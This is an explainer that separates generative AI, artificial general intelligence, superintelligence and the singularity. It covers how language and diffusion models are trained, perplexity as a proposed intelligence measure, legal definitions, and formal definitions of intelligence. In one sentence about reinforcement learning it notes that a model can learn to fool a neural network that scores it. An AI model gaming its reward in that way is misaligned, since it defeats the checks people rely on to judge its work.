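# Telling artificial general intelligence from generative AI, and judging claims of a singularity

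## What the four terms mean and where they come from

Generative AI is a way of building computer systems. Engineers train a model on a large body of text, images or code until it captures the patterns in that material and can produce new material of the same kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability, roughly that of a human across the whole range of mental work. Superintelligence is a higher level, far above the best human minds at nearly all of that work. The singularity is a forecast that technological change will at some point become too fast or too strange for humans to predict or steer, usually because machines have reached or passed the human level.

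Claims about generative AI, AGI, superintelligence and the singularity need different kinds of evidence. The engineers who built a system know whether it is generative. Tests can show whether it is generally intelligent, once people agree on what counts as passing. Neither kind of evidence settles a forecast of superintelligence or a singularity, which depends on how research, hardware and economies would behave in conditions nobody has yet observed. People can easily overlook these differences and conclude from a chatbot's decent legal brief that AGI is here, superintelligence is near and the singularity has started. Any of those conclusions might be right, but the brief alone doesn't establish them.

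Published sources also confuse these terms. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has worked on AI for more than sixty years, is the best-known advocate of the singularity. Picciano, in *New Book*, a blog post on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), gives human-level AI as the simplest definition of the singularity, so the name of a predicted event becomes the name of a level of ability. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms. Kurzweil himself distinguishes them. Penguin, the publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, summarises his schedule as AI beyond the human level by the end of this decade, superintelligence during the 2030s, and the singularity, when people connect their brains directly to AI, by 2045. A reader who took AGI and the singularity for the same event would misdate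 one of them by about fifteen years.

### Generative AI and narrow AI

The older contrast in the field is between general AI and narrow AI. A narrow system does the job its designers built it for and cannot apply that skill to other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have solved a schoolchild's algebra problem or picked out a chessboard in a photograph. For decades, nearly all working AI was narrow.

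"Generative" describes how a system works, while "narrow" and "general" describe the range of things it can do, so a generative system isn't necessarily narrow or general. A model that has learned only from piano recordings and can only compose piano music is both generative and narrow. A computer that copied the workings of a human brain cell by cell might match the breadth of human ability without using a generative model.

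The phrase "generative AI" was used mostly by specialists until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative model that learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually gets further training in following instructions. The phrase soon became the everyday name for chatbots and image generators. People are more tempted to see general intelligence in a chatbot than in a chess computer, because the same chatbot can discuss contract law, cookery and computer code.

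Ray Kurzweil, the field's most famous optimist, did not think that the chatbots of 2024 had reached AGI. *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024) reports that he saw three limitations: they lost earlier input because their working memory was too small, they lacked a sound model of how the physical world behaves, and they missed social cues, such as tone of voice and humour, that text records badly. He expected engineers to fix all three by 2029. The list is two years old and describes models that have since been replaced, so it is no guide to what today's systems lack. It does show that Kurzweil thought generative AI could become AGI but had not yet done so.

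### How AGI got its name

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off a new arms race, and he needed a name for software that could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He defined an AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as it can replace people.

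AI researchers seem not to have noticed Gubrud's paper, and a few years later one of them invented the term again. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread it, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm, but he liked the other suggestions less. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, gives slightly different dates, placing Legg's suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007, rather than Goertzel's 2002 "or so" and 2005.

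Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea as "artificial general intelligence", but Goertzel objected to the older term for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. A person can reject that thesis and still expect machines to do everything that people do.

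Goertzel acknowledged that his own term was imperfect, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that some are just more general than others. If generality comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much of it counts as AGI, and people have disagreed about that from the start. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. A machine with no self-understanding would fail that definition but could meet Gubrud's, which required only the competence that the work demanded. Kurzweil put it more bluntly, telling Science Friday, an American radio programme, that AGI is where "basically a computer can do anything a human can do".

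Gubrud in 1997 and DeepMind's researchers in 2026 both judge whether a system is an AGI by what it can do, regardless of how it works inside. So being generative is not, by itself, evidence that a system is or isn't an AGI.

### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. That is a much higher standard than AGI, because a machine could match a capable adult at everything and still be worse than the best mathematician at mathematics.

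How much higher depends on what "surpass" involves. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge separated weak superhumanity from strong. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs very fast. A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at enormous speed, which would probably not gain any human insight even from a thousand years of living as a dog.

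The distinction helps with an argument of Gubrud's that seems to erase the difference between AGI and superintelligence. He pointed out that a machine equal to a human would not tire or get distracted, and that its owners could make as many copies as factories could supply, without spending twenty years educating each one. Merely matching human intelligence would therefore probably mean exceeding human capability. The argument is persuasive about output, but the advantages it describes are speed and numbers, which is superhumanity in Vinge's weak form. Establishing the strong form would take a further argument.

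### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or the usual equations stop working. Writers on technology have borrowed the word so freely that Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and advocate of one version of the idea, complained of "Singularity paste". He sorted believers into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

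Kurzweil belongs to the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so progress speeds up and people who judge the future by the recent past expect too little. The strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can say with fair precision when inventions such as human-level AI will arrive. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He illustrated exponential growth with a lake on which the lily pads double their number every few days. They cover less than one per cent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it. The lilies doubled at the same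 rate throughout, but the owner could overlook them until near the end. Kurzweil concedes that the growth rates of his singularity stay finite, so the curve has no break and only looks vertical to people living through it.

Vinge's singularity does involve a break. It is an *event horizon*, a point where "our models must be discarded", caused by the creation of minds greater than human. He insisted on that cause because he thought fast progress without such minds would only produce technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He allowed for several sources of these minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Some of those routes start from human beings, so a singularity in Vinge's sense could arrive without AGI.

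In Yudkowsky's strong version of the horizon, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, just as nobody can tell where Deep Blue will move without playing chess at its level. He concludes that the future beyond such minds is absolutely unpredictable. That conclusion is too strong, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it would beat him. Vinge did not go that far, since he thought that reasoning about strong superhumanity could yield "best guesses" about the world afterwards.

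Good's sense, the *intelligence explosion*, refers to a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The core claim is that this cycle will begin. The strong claim is that it will run like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Neither claim requires progress to follow a smooth curve, and a forecaster who believed in an intelligence explosion would have little reason to trust the old trend once the cycle had begun.

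The core claims are broadly compatible, and many people hold more than one of them; Vinge quoted Good with approval and expected a runaway himself. The strong claims contradict each other, as an example adapted from Yudkowsky shows. An engineer extends Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 to predict how powerful computers will be. She also expects machines to overtake human intelligence well before then. She fully accepts accelerating change. But she rejects the strong form of the explosion, in which designers who think at electronic speed would push progress off the old curve, because her curve continues unchanged after smarter-than-human machines arrive. She also rejects the strong form of the horizon, because she makes a definite prediction about 2099. She may be wrong, but her position is coherent, and data that confirmed Moore's law would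 support it without supporting Good's or Vinge's claims.

The same distinctions apply to current claims. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and he described it as part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, not the intelligence explosion Good wrote about.

Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge himself cites an earlier use. He quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of ever-accelerating progress heading towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, without superhuman minds, so the word has been ambiguous from the start.

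Kurzweil's 2005 book drew the first of these senses into an academic dispute. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, published a critique of it, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. McDermott was an insider in the field. *That's AI?* (Sweeney, 2003) lists a textbook he wrote with Eugene Charniak among eight books from which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook, gathered definitions of AI. A 1990 book by Kurzweil is on the same list. Goertzel answered both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He praised Kurzweil for fleshing out one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first arrives through emulation of the human brain, but calling a scenario plausible is a much weaker claim than predicting when it will happen.

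### The order of the questions

Anyone weighing a claim about AGI or the singularity can ask the following questions in order, since an early answer may make later questions unnecessary. For instance, if a speaker uses "singularity" to mean only human-level AI, there is no need to ask about runaway growth.

1. Is the system generative AI in the first place?
2. Which definition of general intelligence is the speaker using?
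3. Does the system meet that definition under test?
4. If the claim is about a singularity, which sense does the speaker intend, and what separate claims does it contain?
5. If the forecast extends a trend, is the trend real, and is there reason to expect it to last?
6. Would faster computers be enough to produce human-level AI, or would something else have to come first?
7. Would machines that improve their successors speed progress up without end, or would each round get harder?
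8. Would one system pull so far ahead of the rest that it could act alone?
9. How good is the forecaster's record, and what do other informed people expect?

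## How to tell whether a system is generative AI

A generative model learns a probability distribution over some kind of data, meaning which examples are likely and which are unlikely, and then samples from it. A classifier only maps an input to a label. Engineers could train both on the same cat and dog photographs. The classifier would take in a photograph and return "cat" or "dog". It couldn't draw a cat, because it only had to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the shape of the ears might be enough. The generative model would have to learn what a whole photograph looks like, and could then produce a picture of a cat that never existed.

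Whether a system is generative AI depends on how engineers built it, and the output alone can mislead. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, produced text by fitting the user's words into templates he had written by hand. It had not learned a distribution, so it wasn't generative in the modern sense. Conversely, a large language model that a company uses to sort its email into spam and not-spam is still generative, even though it outputs only a one-word label.

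The developer's account of how a system was trained is the best evidence of whether it is generative AI. Without one, an outsider can make the same request several times and see whether the answers vary, as they normally do when a system samples them from a probability distribution. This test is weak because operators can turn off the randomness, and a program that uses templates can pick them at random.

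### Next-token prediction, step by step

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model receives "The doctor opened her" and, for simplicity, gives only four tokens a chance of coming next: "bag" (1/2), "door" (1/4), "eyes" (1/8) and "umbrella" (1/8). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute probabilities for the next token. Repeating these steps can produce a sentence or an entire legal brief.

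Training applies the same probabilities to text that people have already written. If the real sentence continues with "door", the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "door". Here that is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. The loss would be zero if the model had given "door" a probability of 1, and about 4.61 if it had given it 1 in 100. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "door" more likely in that context, without anyone writing a rule for it, and moves on to the next token.

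Suppose the real text runs "door and went in", and the model's probabilities for those four tokens are as follows.

| Token in the real text | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| door | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| and | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| went | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| in | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The average loss is 1.39. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity itself undoes the logarithm. In the notation of *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026), for a text of N tokens,

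perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ) ),

which here comes to exp(1.39), or 4. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains the number intuitively: a perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing blindly among four tokens. Lower is better. The same paper warns that perplexity has no universal scale, because it depends on how the software cuts text into tokens and on what the text is about.

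Many image generators use a different method, called diffusion. Engineers take real images, add random noise in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to estimate the noise in a partly noisy image, usually with a caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it gradually. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. Like writing one word after another, diffusion is a way of learning a distribution and sampling from it.

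### What developers add to the model

A model that has only been trained to predict the next token, a stage engineers call pretraining, only continues text. If a user gives it a question, it may well continue with more questions. The products people use add several things to this model, and the term "generative AI" describes some of those additions better than others.

In instruction tuning, engineers train the model further on examples of requests followed by good replies. The model still computes probabilities and the software still samples from them, so "generative AI" still fully describes the system.

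Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes the model more. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job many times, a checker scores each attempt against an answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists a recipe that alternates the two methods: supervised training on examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, another supervised round on selected outputs, and reinforcement learning across all kinds of request. The rewards come from fixed rules because a model can learn to fool a neural network that scores it. After this training, the model still samples tokens, but instead of simply imitating its data it favours whatever earned the reward, which can include solutions that no person wrote. Critics who say a current chatbot just reproduces patterns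 in its training text are describing only pretraining.

A system may also add tools, memory or an agent loop outside the model. With tools, the model writes a request to a calculator or search engine, and ordinary software does the work and returns the result as text. The answer to a long multiplication may therefore come from the calculator, which isn't generative. With memory, the software saves notes and later adds them to the model's input, so the system can behave differently this week because of what happened last week, though the model itself hasn't changed. In an agent loop, the surrounding software (the harness) runs the model repeatedly. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, until the job is finished or fails. The product may be a repaired database, with no new content to look at.

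It is still fair to call such an agent generative AI, because it cannot work without a generative model. But the label describes only the model and leaves out most of what a buyer or regulator would want to know about the whole system.

### Generative and broad are separate properties

Real systems fill three of the four combinations of method and range.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | MAI-Image-2.6, AlphaFold 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
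| Not generative | AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 | No known working system |

MAI-Image-2.6, an image generator from Microsoft AI (2026), makes pictures from text or photo prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of OpenAI's 2026 language models, and people use models like it for tasks ranging from programming to answering medical questions.

The AlphaFold programs, from Google DeepMind, predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 computes a structure directly. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, starting with atoms in random positions and moving them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It also covers the molecules that proteins bind to. The two programs do much the same scientific job, but only AlphaFold 3 is generative AI in the full technical sense, and it is not a general intelligence.

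AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is harder to classify. One of its networks learned from human games to assign a probability to each possible next move, much as a language model does with tokens. A program that only sampled moves from that network would be a generative model of human play. But AlphaGo used the probabilities to guide a search for the move most likely to win, so it seems better to put it in the lower row. Moving it to the upper row would not make it any broader, since it only plays Go.

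Cyc, a project that began in 1984, aimed to build a system that was broad but not generative. It tried to give a computer common sense by having people write down millions of facts and rules, but it never came close to the range of a modern chatbot. A brain emulation would also be broad but not generative, but nobody has built one. The broad systems that people can try today are all generative, which probably explains much of the confusion between generative AI and artificial general intelligence.

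"Broad" in the table is a weaker requirement than "general" in AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult, so a model that attempts every subject but does badly at half of them would be broad without meeting the definition. Tests are needed to determine whether frontier models meet it.

### What popular explainers get wrong

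Explainers for general readers often describe generative AI as task-specific, unlike AGI. Coursera's *Artificial General Intelligence vs. AI*, for example, describes generative models as "designed for specific tasks". This is partly right. Baum and Villasenor (2023) point out in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that an ability to generate content doesn't make a system's intelligence general. Image generators and AlphaFold 3 both generate content without having general intelligence.

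But the contrast fails for the systems that most readers have in mind. Coursera gives answering questions and generating text as examples of ChatGPT's specific tasks, but these are forms of output that can involve many kinds of work, on subjects from tax law to organic chemistry. Baum and Villasenor call the AI of 2023 "highly specialized", but their examples are a chess program and the software behind TikTok's recommendations, driverless cars and Amazon's suggestions, none of which is a chatbot. They later quote researchers who found that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, medicine and law, which is hard to reconcile with calling it highly specialized.

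Boyington (2025) claims in *What is artificial general intelligence?*, an explainer for the course provider edX, that current AI "can't transfer knowledge between tasks". This was already out of date, because GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Her example of an AGI is a healthcare adviser that interprets laboratory results and diagnoses conditions. If it does only that, it is narrow by her own criteria, however well it performs.

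Coursera's explainer also makes a mistake in reasoning when it denies that ChatGPT is AGI "because of how it does what it does", namely by predicting text. The conclusion may be right, but the reason doesn't support it, because Gubrud and DeepMind's researchers define AGI by ability, whatever the mechanism. The explainer then makes self-awareness a requirement of strong AI and equates strong AI with superintelligence, which puts three separate ideas under one name. It also credits Microsoft researchers with a response-time figure that its own source list attributes to OpenAI.

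### Legal definitions

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of their input data in order to generate synthetic content. Under this definition, a model qualifies by its method and output, regardless of how broad its abilities are.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines mainly by breadth. Article 3(63), which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. It exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition doesn't require a model to be generative,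 but *Recital 99*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, calls large generative models "a typical example" of the category.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives regulators a measurable test for general-purpose AI. The model must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The test treats generative output as a sign of generality, which is convenient because the broad models now in use are generative. But a large enough image generator can also count as general-purpose under this test, even though the table above lists it as narrow. Large weather models probably fall outside the category. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the threshold as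 indicative and notes that "significant generality" has no further definition.

The EU AI Act separates models from the systems that contain them, for legal certainty (*Recital 97*). This matches the difference between a language model and the agent built around it. Neither the Act's definition of general-purpose AI nor the Commission's test compares a model with a human, so a company that says its model is general-purpose AI under European law has made no claim about AGI.

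### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the industry use perplexity to compare models across companies. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates most of a model's latent ability, while later training and prompting mainly draw it out. So he thinks a measure rooted in perplexity could serve as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". To start, he published OpenAI's own figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes their source as a fixed snapshot of company code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data.

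| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning in text |
| below 0.8 | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | an upgraded model | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | not yet reached | further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

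The steps look small because the scale is logarithmic. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

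He also listed four difficulties. Companies use different evaluation texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress after pretraining, most notably in reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle. He expects smaller improvements in the score to go with larger jumps in ability near that minimum.

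Microsoft has shown that the comparison problem can be solved when models are tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer. He called access to OpenAI's set a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers might report bits per byte, which measures the loss against a fixed amount of text.

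A more serious problem with perplexity as a measure of intelligence is that it leaves out later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other training after pretraining. Anyone who had watched only perplexity would have concluded that very little was happening. He still thinks the metric is useful for following one family of models over time.

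Perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that predates Pachocki's proposal, studies a simple setting in which a model chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time. By the paper's formula, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident has a log-perplexity of about 0.47. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time and always 85 per cent confident has a log-perplexity of about 0.42, which is better because lower scores are better.

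They also prove that if a model from a common class always chooses the most likely token and can copy a string of zeros of any length with complete confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly even as its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Their experiments used a string of zeros that ends in a single 1. The model gets the last digit wrong, but averaging over thousands of correct digits shrinks the penalty for that error to almost nothing. They saw the same trend in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A model can therefore have an excellent average and still fail at the one token that matters, though this doesn't refute the pattern in OpenAI's data, where lower scores have gone along with greater ability.

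Even a perfectly calibrated average would be a poor measure of generality, because generality depends on range. Two models could have the same score even if one is competent across many subjects and the other is excellent at the most common material and very poor at everything else. OpenAI's evaluation text makes this problem worse because it consists of the company's own code, and Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so finding out whether a model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 can do chemistry requires testing it on chemistry.

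## How to choose a definition of general intelligence

Published definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how much they require. Some are based on the work a machine could take over, while others are based on its mental abilities or how fast it learns. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another, even if everyone agrees on the facts about it.

### Definitions based on work and tasks

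OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure the share, and counting occupations could give a different answer from counting hours or wages. The charter also leaves open whether the machines must already be doing the work or only be capable of it. Some forecasters settle that point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a threshold that machines would meet once they could feasibly fill more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers had adopted them.

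The economic definition appeals to the many people who care about AGI mainly for what it would do to jobs, but economic value is different from mental ability. A firm may replace a clerk with software because the software is cheap, and a machine could match human thinking in activities nobody pays for.

Kurzweil's standard is that an AGI can perform any cognitive task that an educated human can. The word "any" makes this strict, because a machine fails if there is a single task that educated people can do and it can't, and no finite list of successes can prove that it has passed. "An educated human" is less clear. If the machine has to match one educated person, it only needs to be a good generalist. If it has to do whatever some educated person can do, it needs the skills of a tax lawyer, a number theorist and a literary translator all at once, which comes close to superintelligence. In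 popular debate, people often replace "any" with "many", which lets the person making the claim choose the tasks.

### Definitions based on levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, replaces a single threshold with a grid. The grid ranks performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and separates narrow systems from general ones. The levels refer to percentiles of human performance, and "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" best matches what earlier writers meant by AGI, and the framework placed the language models of its time one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". Someone using this framework could call a 2023 chatbot an emerging AGI and mean much less by "AGI" than Kurzweil would.

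*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, brings in the tests that psychologists use on people. An AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition divides cognition into ten areas, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of what people's minds can do. Three areas concern memory: holding information in mind while using it (working memory), storing new long-term memories, and retrieving them later. Two concern the processing of sights and sounds. The other five are speed, mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, and the ability to reason on the spot about an unfamiliar problem.

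Each area is worth 10 per cent, and only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. A model that cannot store new long-term memories can score at most 90 per cent, however good it is at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill and economic value. They also reject the demanding reading of "educated human", asking only for what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not for the combined expertise of all of them.

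Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also use ten faculties, but their list is different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. They treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They would give the system and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school the same tasks under the same conditions, then work out what share of those people the system beats on each faculty.

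They set no official pass mark. They think a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Most people would not be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be higher.

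### Definitions based on learning and goals

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that a test score measures skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

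This definition gives a scale with no natural pass mark. In practice Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks supply one, because they consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people solve easily. Critics can object that a machine's skill at this type of puzzle might not reflect its ability to learn in general. Chollet's defenders reply that the puzzles are diverse, so a system that fails them probably has a real gap in its ability to learn.

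Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

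- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

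For example, environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in them scores about 0.225. A specialist that earns nothing in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, which earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. They conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

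The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want the measure to reward agents that make the simple guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. A drawback of the weights is that success in any one realistic workplace would barely change the score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), and any realistic workplace would take far more bits.

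No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the formula into a usable test is not straightforward. The measure also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. It ignores how much computing power an agent needs, so an agent that needed a planet-sized computer for each move would score the same as one that made identical moves on a phone.

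Goertzel thinks cost matters, because a real system has limited resources and, as he writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), inevitably learns some things much more efficiently than others. His measure of "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which he sets out in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), therefore divides achievement by the resources it took:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ [ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(|T|) × η(Q) ÷ Q] × V, summed over all μ, g, T and Q.

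| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Π_Eff(π) | the efficient pragmatic general intelligence of the agent π |
| μ, g | an environment and a goal |
| T, \|T\| | a period of time and its length |
| Q | an amount of resources, with computing time, memory and energy combined into one number |
| ν(μ) | the weight of the environment |
| γ(g, μ) | the weight of the goal in that environment |
| τ(\|T\|) | 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal in that environment over a period of that length, and 0 if not |
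| η(Q) | the probability that the agent uses the amount Q while pursuing that goal in that environment over that period |
| V | the total reward the agent can expect for that goal, in that environment, over that period |

Dividing by Q can rank an agent above one that most people would call more intelligent. With all the weights equal to 1, an agent that achieves 0.8 with 10 units of resources scores 0.08, while one that achieves only 0.1 with a single unit scores 0.1. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this, which is to report achievement and resource use separately and look for the best trade-offs.

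Goertzel's formula is also more flexible than Legg and Hutter's, since the user chooses the weights ν and γ. If someone put all the weight on chess, Deep Blue would score very well. Goertzel measures range separately, as intellectual breadth, which is higher when an agent's competence is spread across many contexts.

### Rating the definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a method for deciding whether a definition is good enough to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. It gives each definition a high, partial or low rating on five questions:

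1. Testability: could independent people run a test and agree on the result?
2. Breadth: must the system succeed across a range of fields that the definition fixes in advance, or on tasks it wasn't prepared for?
3. Autonomy: does the definition state whether the system has to set its own goals?
4. Standard: does it specify which humans, or what other benchmark, the system has to match?
5. Stability: does the threshold keep its meaning over time, with a record of any changes?

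A definition can rate highly on autonomy whether it requires autonomy or rules it out. It loses marks only if it is vague about autonomy or doesn't mention it. The method also includes an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

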